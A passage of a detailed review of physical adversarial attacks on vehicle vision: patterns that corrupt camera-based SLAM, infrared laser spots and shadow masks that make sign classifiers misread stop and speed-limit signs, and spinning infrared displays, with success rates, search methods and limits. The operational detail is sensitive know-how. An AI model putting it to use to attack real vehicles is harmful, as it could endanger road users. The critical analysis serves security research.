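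The team then hid similar patterns in roadside posters and measured the root-mean-square error, an average distance between the estimated and true positions that gives large errors extra weight. In a rural area, the error of a newer program, ORB-SLAM3, rose from 13.9 to 25.4 metres. The test routes were only 20 to 80 metres long, so the error was already large without the posters. A recording from a parking garage, to which the researchers added the patterns digitally, gives a cleaner comparison. ORB-SLAM3's error there rose from 1.6 to 8.4 metres, and ORB-SLAM2 lost track of its position.

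Chen and colleagues also showed that a position error can make a robot move the wrong way. Without interference, a small wheeled robot drove straight down a corridor 2 metres wide. With a pattern on a rubbish bin, the robot's map showed the corridor bending, and the robot steered into the wall.

The closest real counterpart to the parked-car example is an experiment by Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*. They pointed a stationary camera at a screen showing a visible pattern that moved steadily in one direction. After 30 seconds, ORB-SLAM3 calculated that the camera had travelled up to 252 metres, an average of about 30 km/h. That distance may not be to scale, because software with only one camera can recover the shape of a path but not its true size, and it is unclear whether the program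 also used the camera's depth measurements. The screen also filled much of the view. In a simulation of the test, the effect weakened or the program lost track in most cases once the screen covered less than about half of the image, which fits the reasoning about outnumbered points.

False matches can also make the car's estimated position jump. SLAM programs check whether the car has returned to a place it has already mapped, and if so they correct the accumulated error. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on the sensors of robotic vehicles, describes an experiment in which researchers added objects and visible patches to make two places look alike. ORB-SLAM2 found 34 matching points, registered a return to the earlier place, and moved the vehicle's estimated position there.

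None of these position errors involved the Tesla. The Lincoln also carried radar and several lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, but the failed trajectory came from its camera-based SLAM. A car that combines SLAM with other sensors could catch the mistake. Wheel sensors would show that a parked car is not moving, and Wang and colleagues accept that satellite positioning could correct the trajectory outdoors.

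### How much of this still applies?

Chen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original study, later wrote that the 2021 attack needed customised hardware and worked only against ORB-SLAM2 in an indoor parking lot at night. The 2021 paper had presented cheap, off-the-shelf lamps as one of the attack's advantages. Both descriptions can be true, since an attacker can buy the lamps ready-made but still has to build them into a signal or fit them to a drone.

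Sato and colleagues object that the infrared source must point precisely at a camera on a moving car. This is a serious difficulty for the tests that dazzled cameras or used a drone. Wang and colleagues say their attacks succeed less often as speed rises, because both vehicles vibrate, but they give no figures. Aiming is less of a problem for the fake traffic light, which can shine towards all approaching traffic as a real one does, and for fixed lamps in a garage. Sunlight is a problem for all these methods. Wang and colleagues worked mainly at night, and say that by day a camera can still detect the lamps but the results are unpredictable.

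The tests are also at least five years old, and the paper does not identify the Tesla's software version. A newer version might check a signal's size, compare its position with a map or require several cameras to agree, and newer cameras might respond differently to infrared. It is also uncertain whether the 2021 car's cameras lacked infrared-cut filters. Sato and colleagues say that Model 3 cameras have none, but they cite only the study by Wang and colleagues. The tests show that infrared reached the sensor, but this could also happen if a strong lamp shone straight through a weak filter.

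No independent team appears to have published a repeat of the Tesla tests. Wang and colleagues do not mention reporting their findings to Tesla, and it is unclear whether the company ever responded.

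## How does an infrared laser spot change what the machine reads on a real sign?

A camera without an infrared-cut filter records an infrared laser spot as a grainy, purplish disc on the sign. A disc of the right size, brightness and position makes research software misread the sign or fail to find it. Sato and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 on real stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, first indoors and then from a slowly moving car. Their best spots worked against every system they tried indoors, but on stop signs the same spot often failed when the viewpoint, lighting or software changed.

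### Why light the sign and not the camera?

An attacker who shines a laser at a sign has to aim only once, instead of tracking a moving camera to dazzle it. The sign stays still, and its surface scatters the laser light in many directions, so every camera with a view of the sign receives some of it.

A laser suits this attack because its beam stays narrow, while light from an LED spreads out and fades. In the longest-range test by Sato and colleagues, the classifier misread a speed limit sign every time the laser was within 25 metres of it. Beyond that distance, the spot became too dim and spread out, and the attack's success rate fell to zero.

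The lit disc on the sign keeps its shape, and a camera sees it from the side much as it sees a circle of paint. When the researchers moved the camera up to 1.5 metres sideways, the spot's effect on the pixel values fell by at most 18 per cent, which fits this explanation. The paper gives a less convincing one, that the scattered waves keep the direction and circular shape of the original beam, but light that leaves the sign in all directions cannot also keep one direction.

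Results may differ on public road signs, because their retroreflective sheeting returns much of the light towards its source. The paper describes its test signs only as aluminium. If they lacked this sheeting, a camera well to one side of the laser might record a weaker spot on an ordinary road sign than on the test signs.

### Where the grain comes from

The grain in the disc is called speckle. Laser light is coherent, meaning its waves stay in step. A sign's surface is rough on the scale of a wavelength, which is less than a thousandth of a millimetre, even though it looks smooth. Light from neighbouring points on the sign therefore travels slightly different distances to the camera, and the waves arrive partly out of step.

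For two waves that would each produce brightness I₀ alone, the combined brightness is

I = 2·I₀·(1 + cos(2πΔ/λ))

where Δ is the difference in distance and λ is the wavelength. With the 780 nm laser used in most of the tests, waves that travel equal distances reinforce each other and give 4·I₀. A difference of 390 nm makes them cancel, which leaves darkness. A bump only 195 nm high is enough for this, since the light covers the extra height on the way in and again on the way out. Thousands of such bumps contribute to every point in the image, and the result is a random pattern of bright and dark grains.

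Daylight and headlamps don't produce visible speckle on a sign because they mix many wavelengths whose waves are not in step, so the variations in brightness average out.

When the camera moves, the distances from the bumps to the lens change, so the grains shift even though the spot stays in the same place on the sign. This makes the spot harder to simulate. It also gave the team a basis for a detector, after an existing defence called PatchCleanser had failed against simulated spots.

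### How the researchers chose the spot

Sato and colleagues searched for good spots on a computer and then tested the results with a real laser. They began by photographing a sign with and without the spot, averaging ten frames of each to reduce random noise. Subtracting one average from the other leaves what they call a trace, a record of how much the laser changed each pixel. If X is a clean photograph of a sign and T is a trace, the simulated attack is

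X′ = X + T, with T moved to position (x, y)

The same light changes red and white paint by different amounts, so the team also adjusted the trace to the surface colour.

This method avoids calculating speckle from the shape of the surface. In their slides, Sato and colleagues compare a photograph of a real spot with images made by two common graphics techniques, blending a translucent disc into the picture and tracing rays of light. The classifier gave each of the three images a different label. A search based on either technique could have chosen a spot that worked only in the simulation.

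The team could not photograph every combination of size and strength, so they estimated the traces in between using FILM, a neural network designed to turn pairs of similar photographs into slow-motion video. FILM generated the intermediate traces as if they were missing frames. Averaging two traces would have removed the grain. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have values of 200 and 40 in one trace and 40 and 200 in the other, both average to 120 and the speckle disappears.

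The search then covered only four numbers: the spot's diameter, strength and two position coordinates. It used expectation over transformation to find the values that most reduced the average confidence in the correct label. The algorithm sorts the settings it has tried into better and worse ones, then proposes new settings similar to the better ones.

According to the paper, the method also finds the weakest and smallest spot that works. But the published formula has no penalty for strength or size, so it would favour a larger or brighter spot whenever that lowered the model's confidence.

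Most of the evidence for the team's claim that high-quality interpolation is essential comes from one classifier. Without interpolation, the search still reached a success rate of 90 per cent or more in three of four combinations of sign and classifier. In the fourth, which used a stop sign, the rate was only 20 per cent, but FILM raised it to 100. In a further test, the researchers made the spot so bright that more than half its pixels reached their maximum value. The attack succeeded with a smaller disc against every classifier they tried. Saturation hides much of the grain, so reproducing the speckle exactly probably matters less when the laser is strong.

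### Why a random spot does worse

A classifier relies on some parts of a sign more than others. A spot over a digit can hide the feature that distinguishes one speed limit from another, while a spot of the same size on the blank border changes as many pixels but affects little that the classifier uses.

To measure how much the search helped, Sato and colleagues also put spots at random places. On stop signs, random spots never fooled three of the four systems and fooled the fourth in 20 per cent of cases. The optimised spots fooled all four every time. On speed limit signs, random spots succeeded in 10, 60, 64 and 100 per cent of cases, depending on the system, so someone with no model to query would have had a fair chance. (An appendix to the paper says that random spots succeeded in at most 20 per cent of cases on speed limit signs, which contradicts the main results.)

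The system that random spots always fooled performed poorly even without an attack, scoring 18.3 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection accuracy. It therefore means little that the optimised spot always fooled it too.

The comparison also mixes the effects of position and size. Every random spot was 15 cm across, while the optimised spots averaged about 21 cm on stop signs and 31 cm on speed limit signs, or about two and four times the area, according to the paper's figures for a related test. *WIP* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023), an indoor pilot study, kept the spot at 15 cm and optimised only its position. The attack succeeded in every image with the optimised position, while random positions succeeded in 6.75 per cent of cases on the stop sign and 34 per cent on the speed limit sign. Position alone clearly matters, although each perfect score comes from only 40 similar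 images of one sign.

### How general were the indoor results?

Sato and colleagues ran the main indoor tests in a dim room, at 100 lux, with the camera 3 metres from the sign. They tested two-stage classifiers trained on German or American sign photographs, and single-stage detectors trained on signs or on everyday objects. The optimised spots succeeded in every trial for all eight combinations of sign and system.

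The team then tried four cameras: two automotive models, a general-purpose camera and a webcam. With two classifiers for each of the two signs, this made 16 combinations. The spot succeeded in every trial for 15 of them and in 90 per cent of trials for the other.

These results cover a range of sensors, but they don't show that cars commonly lack infrared-cut filters. The researchers removed the filter from one of the two automotive cameras, which has an OmniVision sensor. They don't mention removing a filter from the other, which has an OnSemi sensor and is used in Baidu's Apollo, a platform for automated driving. In their slides, they report that they confirmed one commercially available car has no filter, but they don't name the car.

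Changing the viewpoint made the attack fail more often than changing the camera did. The researchers prepared spots for one camera position and tested them at 14 positions with four combinations of sign and classifier, 56 cases in all. The spot always worked in 41 cases, sometimes in two and never in 13. Moving the camera sideways reduced the spot's effect more than moving it closer or further away. The researchers attribute this to the software cropping and rescaling the sign, which cancels much of the effect of distance, whereas a new viewing angle changes the speckle.

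According to the text, the team recorded the traces with the camera 2 metres in front of the sign and 1 metre to the side. Three of the four spots failed every time at that position, which is hard to explain unless the description contains a mistake or the simulation was less reliable than the headline figures suggest.

The team prepared a spot for each single-stage detector at 6 metres, then tested it at 4, 5, 6 and 7 metres. The spot always worked on the speed limit sign, but results on the stop sign differed widely between detectors. YOLOv3, a widely used detector, missed the stop sign at 6 metres but detected it every time at the other three distances. YOLOv5, a newer version, missed it in 90 to 100 per cent of trials at 5, 6 and 7 metres but in only 10 per cent at 4 metres. A car approaching the stop sign would pass through all these distances, so the spot might hide the sign from YOLOv3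 only briefly.

To attack stop signs reliably, the attacker also needs to know the design of the model. When the researchers tried spots prepared for one classifier on three other network designs, the speed limit attacks always worked, but the stop sign attacks failed in five of six cases. In their comparison of attacks, Kühr and colleagues list the laser attack as transferable between models, which is right for speed limit signs but mostly wrong for stop signs. Sato and colleagues attribute the difference to contrast, since the false colour of the spot stands out more on white than on red.

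All of these were research models. The two-stage classifiers shrank each sign to 60 by 60 pixels, and one was only 81 per cent accurate on its clean test images. When the team randomly shifted their hand-cropped images to imitate an imperfect first stage, the speed limit attack kept working, but the stop sign attack succeeded less often as the shifts grew.

### What happened outdoors?

For the driving tests, Sato and colleagues mounted a camera in a car and drove towards the sign from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 km/h. They chose these low speeds because of safety and the size of the test site. The table gives the percentage of video frames that the classifier got wrong, as a range over the three speeds. ARTS and LISA are American collections of sign images, and GTSRB is a German one.

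| Sign and training data | OnSemi, night | OnSemi, day | OmniVision, night | OmniVision, day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, ARTS | 100 | 91–100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop, GTSRB | 85–99 | 80–88 | 100 | 99–100 |
| Speed limit, ARTS | 100 | 100 | 89–96 | 100 |
| Speed limit, LISA | 99–100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The lowest rate, given elsewhere in the paper as 80.5 per cent, came from the German-trained classifier by day at 13 km/h. At that speed, the car covers 12 metres in about 3.3 seconds, so a camera running at 30 frames a second records about 100 frames. The classifier would have read the stop sign correctly in about 20 of them. The paper doesn't give the number of passes in each condition, so the percentages are little guide to how much one approach differs from the next.

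The starting distance of twelve metres is a more serious limit. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs more than that to stop, so the driving tests do not cover the distances at which a car at normal town speed would have to react to the sign.

According to the paper, the spots covered between 7 and 17 per cent of the sign outdoors, but this range is approximate. A 31 cm spot is reported to cover 13.1 per cent of a stop sign in one test and 7.9 per cent of a speed limit sign in another, though the speed limit sign is smaller, so the same spot should cover a larger share of it.

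### How much does daylight weaken the spot?

A camera in a bright scene lowers its sensitivity automatically, so the same infrared light changes the pixel values less. Indoors, Sato and colleagues found that the change followed

change in pixel value = constant − 40.1 · log(ambient light)

Each doubling of the room light therefore removes the same number of brightness steps. The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but on the usual 256-step scale, the loss per doubling is about 12 steps if the base is 10 and about 28 if the logarithm is natural.

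The team prepared spots at 100 lux and tested them at other light levels from 50 to 300 lux. The speed limit attack always worked. The stop sign attack kept working between 100 and 230 lux, but its success rate dropped sharply above that. An attacker could prepare a new spot for brighter conditions, but could not easily keep one spot working as clouds passed or evening fell.

Ambient light in the outdoor tests averaged 120 lux at night and 982 lux by day. The daytime figure matches a very dull day, and direct sun can be more than sixty times brighter. The team also moved the laser closer to the sign for the daytime tests to reach the needed strength within their safety limits, so the day and night results are not directly comparable.

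The researchers say the attack would probably need a Class 4 laser, the most hazardous category, in strong sunshine, but they did not test this. Kühr and colleagues object to laser attacks partly because the light can injure people's eyes. Infrared light is more dangerous in this respect because people don't blink or look away from a beam they cannot see.

### Why did the predicted labels fail to carry over?

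The search lowers confidence in the correct label but doesn't target a particular wrong label. Suppose the simulation gives a stop sign scores of 0.15 for "stop", 0.44 for "yield" and 0.41 for "no entry". Another camera records the spot as slightly bluer, and the scores become 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45. The attack succeeds with both cameras, but the simulation predicted "yield" and the second camera's image is read as "no entry".

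In tests by Sato and colleagues, the classifier misread a stop sign under attack differently with each of the four cameras, as "yield", "no U-turn", "no entry" and "traffic signals". Its confidence ranged from 36 to 100 per cent, so a system that ignored uncertain answers might have rejected some of these labels.

The team measured the mismatch with a simulation consistency rate, the share of real trials that produced the label predicted in simulation. For the speed limit sign, the rate was zero for both classifiers with the general-purpose camera and for one of them with the webcam. False colour, and how it changes with the spot's size and strength, varies between sensors, so a simulation that suits one camera can be wrong for another.

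Changing light made the result even harder to predict. In the night drives, the classifier trained on ARTS misread the speed limit sign in 89 to 100 per cent of frames, but never as the sign the simulation had predicted.

The danger of a misread sign depends heavily on which wrong label the car assigns. A car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit may drive into a junction, while one that reads it as "yield" may slow down. In an appendix, Sato and colleagues say that most attacks on speed limit signs produced "stop", perhaps because the coloured disc shares some features with a stop sign. That error could make a car brake for no visible reason. An attacker using this method could often cause a mistake but could not reliably choose which one. Zimmer and colleagues attribute this limit to the small range of patterns a laser spot can produce.

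## Can infrared patterns be shaped to make the machine read a chosen sign?

Yes, infrared patterns can make the machine read a chosen sign, but researchers have so far shown this only with research software and in modest light. In a study released in September 2025, Zimmer and colleagues picked a wrong label in advance, such as "speed limit 30" for a sign that says 100, and searched for an infrared pattern that would produce it. Most of their patterns worked on real signs, even when the camera was in a car moving at 30 km/h. In June 2026, Kühr and colleagues described a spinning infrared display whose pattern an attacker can change or switch off remotely. It made many models misread signs, but the team did not choose what the models would read instead.

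Both methods offer more freedom than the laser spot that Sato and colleagues used, which could vary only in size, strength and position.

### A shadow made of squares

Zimmer and colleagues shine infrared light at the whole sign through a mask that shades parts of it. In their tests on real signs, the mask follows a 16 by 16 grid laid over the image of the sign, and each square is either lit or dark. This allows 2²⁵⁶ patterns, although squares outside the sign's outline have no effect. The squares are coarse because a projected shadow has soft edges and a camera some metres away cannot resolve fine detail.

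The camera records ordinary colours in the shadow and false colour everywhere else. If x is the ordinary image, the result is

x′ = P · x + (1 − P) · IR(x)

where P is 1 for a pixel in shadow and 0 for a pixel in infrared light. IR(x) is the team's colour-shift formula, which adds a fraction of a pixel's red value to each of its three channels.

Suppose infrared light raises a pixel's red value by 40%, its green by 20% and its blue by 30% (invented numbers). A white pixel with the values 150, 150 and 150 becomes 210, 180 and 195, a pale pink. A black pixel with the values 20, 20 and 20 becomes 28, 24 and 26, and still looks black. A white pixel shaded from the infrared light stays at 150, which looks dark next to the pink. So although infrared light can only brighten a sign, a shadow in that light can look like a dark stroke that isn't on the sign.

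Real paint may reflect more or less infrared than its red value suggests, so the team checked the formula against photographs. Their dataset, GTSRB-IR-100, contains 100 images of ten signs, five on a stand and five already in place outdoors. They photographed each sign at five distances up to 7 metres, once in ordinary light and once with an added infrared lamp, and recorded the light level at the sign's surface. Zimmer and colleagues believe the dataset is the only public set of traffic-sign images with infrared lighting.

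The search found a working pattern every time with the real infrared photographs, and in 88 to 94 per cent of cases with simulated infrared, depending on the number of squares. The team concludes that the simulation is a "tight worst-case emulation" of reality. "Worst-case" seems fair because real infrared light made the attack easier, but the search needed roughly 2 to 11 times as many queries with simulated light, which is a wide gap for an emulation described as "tight". The dataset is also too small to cover much variation in paint, weather or cameras.

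### How the search works

The search begins with a random set of k dark squares. At each step it moves some of them, asks the classifier for its probabilities and keeps the new pattern only if the margin falls, meaning that the classifier has come closer to the desired mistake. The number of squares it moves at step i is

n(i) = (k/2) · (2/k)^(i/Q), rounded up

where Q is the maximum number of queries. With 64 dark squares and 1,000 queries, the search moves 32 squares at first, 6 at the halfway point and 1 at the end. It therefore makes large changes early and small corrections later. It stops as soon as the margin becomes negative.

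Zimmer and colleagues compared this search with placing the squares at random. In untargeted attacks on simulated German signs, the search succeeded in 90.6 per cent of cases on average and random placement in 45.4 per cent. But the search used an average of 123 queries per image and random placement only one, so the comparison shows little about how much better the search is than repeated guessing. The classifier was fragile, though, since a single random pattern made it misread the sign almost half the time.

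Zimmer and colleagues ran most of their simulations on two small networks, GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, which many earlier studies also used. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) found that both were "significantly more susceptible" to attack than general-purpose networks and recommended testing new attacks on a wider range of networks. Zimmer and colleagues also tried three larger networks, and the search fooled each of them in more than 97 per cent of cases. Those attacks were untargeted and took place in simulated near-darkness, so they don't show how well a larger network would resist an attack aimed at a chosen label in better light.

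### Chosen labels in simulation

For targeted attacks, Zimmer and colleagues chose three misreadings that could each cause a dangerous driving error: a speed limit read as the lowest available one, a speed limit read as the highest, and a stop sign read as a speed limit. They also tested untargeted attacks on all types of sign, and hiding attacks on single-stage detectors. The table gives the percentage of images for which the search succeeded. The first four results columns are for German signs tested on GTSRB-CNN, and the last is for stop signs and European speed limits tested on the detector YOLOv8.

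| Light at the sign (lux) | To lowest limit | To highest limit | Stop to speed limit | Any wrong label | Sign not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 95.1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 95.6 | 99.8 | 73.4 | 94.9 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 92.5 | 99.6 | 69.2 | 93.6 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 81.4 | 95.9 | 57.2 | 89.0 | 99.2 |
| 4,000 | 41.1 | 62.7 | 15.1 | 67.9 | 95.4 |
| 5,000 | 4.7 | 10.4 | 1.3 | 28.6 | 84.5 |

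As the surrounding light gets brighter, attempts to produce a chosen label fail first. At 5,000 lux, the infrared lamp adds so little to the image that the search can seldom make the chosen label score highest, though it can still find some wrong label for more than a quarter of the signs. Hiding a sign is easier than either, because the search only has to lower the detector's confidence below a threshold. A second detector, Faster R-CNN, was harder to fool and missed 56.3 per cent of signs at 5,000 lux.

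In dim light, two of the targeted attacks have higher success rates than the untargeted one, even though a chosen wrong label also counts as a wrong label. This is possible because the tests used different images. The targeted tests covered only speed limit and stop signs, while the untargeted test included all 43 types of German sign, some of which are harder to disguise.

American signs were easier to attack. Even at 5,000 lux, the search found patterns that made the classifier read 63 per cent of speed limit signs as the lowest limit and 26 per cent of stop signs as speed limits. Zimmer and colleagues attribute this partly to the American classifier having fewer labels to distinguish.

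Their success rates varied between signs, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the choice of signs has only a minor effect. At 2,000 lux, the search turned 99.3 per cent of the 30 km/h signs into 20 km/h signs, but only 81.3 per cent of the 60 km/h signs, and stop signs were harder to change than either. The team suggests that this is because stop signs look so unlike speed limits. But priority-road signs, which are yellow and white diamonds, look no more like speed limits, and the search turned up to 98 per cent of them into a chosen yield, roadworks or speed limit sign. For yield signs, the best rate was 85 per cent. Visual similarity evidently explains only part of why some labels are easier to reach than others.

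In these simulations the search made a new pattern for every photograph. On a road, one pattern has to work throughout a car's approach.

### Chosen labels on real signs

For the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues used expectation over transformation to design patterns meant to work across many simulated views. For each goal, they chose one pair of labels, such as a 100 km/h sign to be read as 30 km/h, and made ten patterns. The classifier read the signs correctly under infrared light with no pattern, so the shadows, not the lamp alone, caused the errors.

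The next table shows the percentage of the ten patterns that worked with a stationary camera, and the percentage of video frames in which a pattern worked with a moving car.

| Test | Lower speed limit | Higher speed limit | Stop to speed limit | Any wrong label | Sign not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, stationary | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Outdoors, stationary | 90 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
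| Outdoors, 10 km/h | 99.4 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 84.8 | 79.8 |
| Outdoors, 30 km/h | 98.0 | 90.0 | 84.5 | 84.4 | 85.7 |

These are the best results so far for making a machine read a particular wrong sign in infrared, but the samples are small. A true success rate of about 75 per cent could still produce ten successes out of ten. In a separate outdoor test, seven out of ten patterns made the machine read a yield sign as a priority-road sign, which would tell a car that it has right of way.

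The team tested different distances and angles indoors by placing the camera 4 to 9 metres from the sign and 1.5 to 2.5 metres to one side. With the camera 2 metres to the side, all ten patterns for a higher speed limit worked at every distance. At 1.5 metres to the side, all ten worked from 4 and 5 metres, but six to nine worked from further back. At 2.5 metres to the side, five worked from 5 metres and all ten from 6 metres or more.

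These changes affected the untargeted patterns less, and all ten worked at 14 of the 17 positions. The researchers attribute most of the losses at 1.5 metres to the lamp's own reflection, which is more prominent from that side. Such glare disrupts targeted attacks more because it can change the classifier's output from the chosen wrong label to a different wrong one. The team tested hiding attacks only at 7, 8 and 9 metres. Every pattern worked at 7 and 8 metres, and seven to ten of them worked at 9 metres.

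In one indoor test, the researchers replaced the main camera with an automotive model that Sato and colleagues had also used, and nine of ten patterns meant to be read as a lower speed limit still worked.

Ambient light is a bigger constraint. Both the indoor and outdoor tests averaged 1,000 lux, which outdoors means a very dull day. The team's lamp produced clear patterns up to 1,100 lux, and a weaker lamp in early tests worked only up to 300. Nobody has tested the simulation's predictions for 2,000 or 3,000 lux with a real lamp, and ordinary overcast daylight is often around 10,000.

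Headlights made no significant difference between 4 and 9 metres. Zimmer and colleagues attribute this to European rules that limit the light from dipped headlamps to about 22 lux at the height of a sign 9 metres away. Their explanation omits the sign's retroreflective sheeting, which looks much brighter to the camera than an ordinary surface would under the same light. The measurement is better evidence than the explanation, but the team does not report the light level during the test.

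### What the drives measured

Each driving test began 30 metres from the sign, further than a car needs for an emergency stop from 50 km/h. Sato and colleagues had started at 12 metres. The longer approach makes these tests more relevant to real driving, although speeds were kept to 30 km/h or less for safety.

The percentages are less precise than they look. In discussing defences, Zimmer and colleagues describe one video in which the classifier gave the chosen label in all but one of 163 frames. This rate, 99.4 per cent, matches the highest figure for a moving car in the table, so that figure may come from a single pass. The untargeted rates are lower than the targeted ones, even though untargeted attacks are easier. The researchers attribute such fluctuations to small differences in the driving path and changes over several hours of testing.

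The rates also don't show where the correct readings occurred. At 30 km/h, the classifier did not report a speed limit in 15.5 per cent of the frames of the stop sign. If those frames were consecutive and the car kept a steady speed, they would span about 4.6 metres of road, or just over half a second of driving. A correct reading 25 metres from the sign would leave time to brake gently, but at 5 metres the car could barely stop.

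In the drives, the classifier also received images already cropped to the sign, so the tests do not show whether a complete system would have found the sign in every frame.

### A display that needs time to draw

Kühr and colleagues put their infrared source in front of the sign instead of shining it from a distance. Small infrared lamps on two spinning blades trace out a disc. Advertisers use visible versions of such displays, which rely on persistence of vision, the eye's tendency to merge rapid flashes into one image. People cannot see the infrared light, and the blades spin too fast for the eye to follow, so the sign stays readable.

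A camera merges the flashes in a different way. It adds up all the light that arrives during the exposure time, so it records the whole pattern only if the exposure lasts for at least one rotation:

t_exp ≥ 1 / f_rot

Here t_exp is the exposure time in seconds and f_rot is the number of rotations per second. A long enough exposure also removes most of the distortion from the rolling shutter, the row-by-row readout that makes fast-moving objects look bent.

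The paper gives no rotation speed. At 30 rotations per second, for example, one rotation takes 33 milliseconds, and a camera might well collect light for that long at dusk. In bright daylight it might need only 1 millisecond, in which each blade would turn about 11 degrees and the two together would fill 6 per cent of the disc. To complete a rotation in 1 millisecond, the display would have to spin 1,000 times a second, and the tips of a disc 30 cm wide would move at about 940 metres per second, nearly three times the speed of sound. Two blades can fill a plain disc in half a turn, which would halve the speed needed, but the tips would still be supersonic.

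Kühr and colleagues acknowledge that this condition rules out tests in bright daylight, so they worked indoors and at night. They expect the attack to be useful mainly at dawn and after dark. The method used by Zimmer and colleagues does not depend on this condition, because their shadow is present during the whole exposure, however short. It fails in bright light only because the infrared lamp is too weak relative to the surrounding light.

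### Where the display works and where it fails

Kühr and colleagues chose where to put the disc by simulating it at many points on the sign, varying the brightness, size and viewing angle, and counting the wrong labels at each point. They did this for two networks trained on German signs, ResNet-50 and the smaller of two ConvNeXt models. Then they filmed a real sign and display for 30 seconds from each distance and counted the frames each network mislabeled.

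The table gives the percentage of misread frames for a full disc 30 cm wide.

| Sign and network | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, ResNet-50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop, ConvNeXt small | 40.69 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 km/h, ResNet-50 | 3.34 | 76.69 | 100 | 56.01 |
| 30 km/h, ConvNeXt small | 4.05 | 83.52 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop, badly placed disc, ResNet-50 | 1.45 | 5.26 | 85.80 | 100 |
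| Stop, badly placed disc, ConvNeXt small | 0 | 0 | 1.19 | 62.97 |

On the 30 km/h sign, the disc almost never fooled ResNet-50 at 5 metres and always fooled it at 15. Distance could matter because the glare around a bright disc covers more of a sign that is small in the image. That would also explain why the badly placed disc, which partly covered the letter S, had little effect up close but often worked from 20 metres. But glare cannot be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 did better at 20 metres than at 15.

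Size has no simple effect either. At 5 metres, a disc 20 cm wide made ResNet-50 misread the speed limit sign in 98 per cent of frames, far more than the larger disc did. Discs 10 and 15 cm wide caused no misreadings at 5 metres but made it misread every frame from 10 metres onwards. The discs were also in different positions, so the tests do not show the effect of size alone.

When the blades turned with the lamps off, both networks read the signs correctly in nearly all cases, which confirms that the infrared light caused the errors. But the camera stayed in one position throughout each 30-second film, so a rate of 100 per cent means that the attack worked steadily from that spot. A camera half a metre away might have given a different result.

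Kühr and colleagues argue that a correct reading at close range may come too late. The argument is strong for stop signs, because a car travelling at 50 km/h that first recognises one from 5 metres away cannot stop in time. For a speed limit, a late reading may only mean that the car slows down shortly after passing the sign.

At night, with car headlamps lighting the sign, the full disc worked better at 5 metres. ResNet-50 misread every frame of the speed limit sign, up from 3.34 per cent, because the camera adjusted to the dark and the infrared lamps stood out more. A pattern of two opposite wedges did worse on the stop sign. ConvNeXt misread every frame at 5 metres but only 0.21 per cent at 15. The researchers attribute this to an exposure shorter than one rotation, which is odd because exposures usually get longer at night. Bright reflections from the headlamps may have shortened the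 exposure, or the wedges may have drifted and blurred during a long one.

### Twelve models and five drives

The team tested the disc on ten further models, making twelve in all. Seven of the twelve were trained on images of German signs and five on images of everyday objects. On the stop sign, six of the ten additional models made no mistakes at 5 metres but misread or missed the sign in every frame at 20. Two others failed in fewer than a tenth of frames at 5 metres and in every frame at 20. Faster R-CNN recognised the sign every time at all four distances. One of the models made mistakes at 15 and 20 metres even with the lamps off, so infrared does not fully account for its high error rates at those distances.

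Only the German-trained models can recognise the 30 km/h sign. At 5 metres, the disc fooled four of the five additional models in at least 98 per cent of frames but never fooled the fifth. The two networks the team had used to choose the position were among the hardest to fool at that distance, which suggests that the simulation did not represent close views well.

For the driving tests, Kühr and colleagues attached a disc 15 cm wide to the speed limit sign in an indoor car park. They drove towards it five times from 30 metres away, at no more than 10 km/h, and ran the seven German-trained models on each video. The share of misread frames ranged from 23 per cent, for the larger ConvNeXt model in one drive, to 98 per cent, for ResNeXt-101 in another.

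Results for the same model also varied from drive to drive. ResNet-50 misread 28 per cent of frames in one drive and 64 per cent in another that was meant to be identical. Differences this large at walking or cycling pace are a reason to treat single driving results, including those of Zimmer and colleagues, as rough estimates. Both teams also ran most of their tests on the same model of Sony image sensor without an infrared-cut filter, so their agreement is not evidence about cameras in general.

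### Changing the pattern without choosing the label

Kühr and colleagues describe their attack as dynamic and able to hit specific targets. By "targets" they mean vehicles, not labels, since an attacker can switch the pattern on for one car and off for the next. Their search counts any wrong label as a success, so the attack is untargeted in this field's terms.

In simulation, ResNet-50 most often classified the stop sign as "road work", but with the real display it usually chose "no vehicles". The researchers point to the red of the real sign, which looked different from the simulated red because of reflections and white balance. With the smaller discs, the most common label was "speed limit 50" in simulation and again "no vehicles" in the real test.

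The classifier may output that label because the display makes the sign look blank, and "no vehicles" is the closest blank sign among its classes. The German "no vehicles" sign is a blank white disc with a red border. A bright disc in the middle of a speed limit sign hides the number and leaves something similar, and a bright disc on a red stop sign also looks fairly similar.

An attacker cannot choose the colour of an infrared display, because infrared light has only the false colour that the camera gives it. The team built a visible-light version of the display to test how much colour matters. In front of a stop sign, blue, cyan and magenta discs caused errors in every frame at all four distances, while red, green and yellow ones caused none at 5 metres. The team's camera recorded infrared as magenta, so the infrared display might work less well on a camera that records it as red.

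Zimmer and colleagues do choose the label, but their pattern is not a readable sign either. Every trained reader understands a road sign in the same way, as did any machine that knew the code for the infrared barcodes 3M tested near Detroit. The grid of shadows has meaning only for the classifier that guided the search. The search does not favour patterns that look like a 30, so another network might read the grid as something else or ignore it.

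The researchers tested patterns made for one network on others, but only in simulation at 10 lux, and they counted any wrong label as a success. Between 56 and 77 per cent of the patterns still worked. The researchers conclude that an attacker need not query the target car's own classifier. That is plausible for untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do. The share of patterns that would produce the same chosen label on another network is unknown. It cannot be higher than the share that produced any wrong label, and could be much lower.

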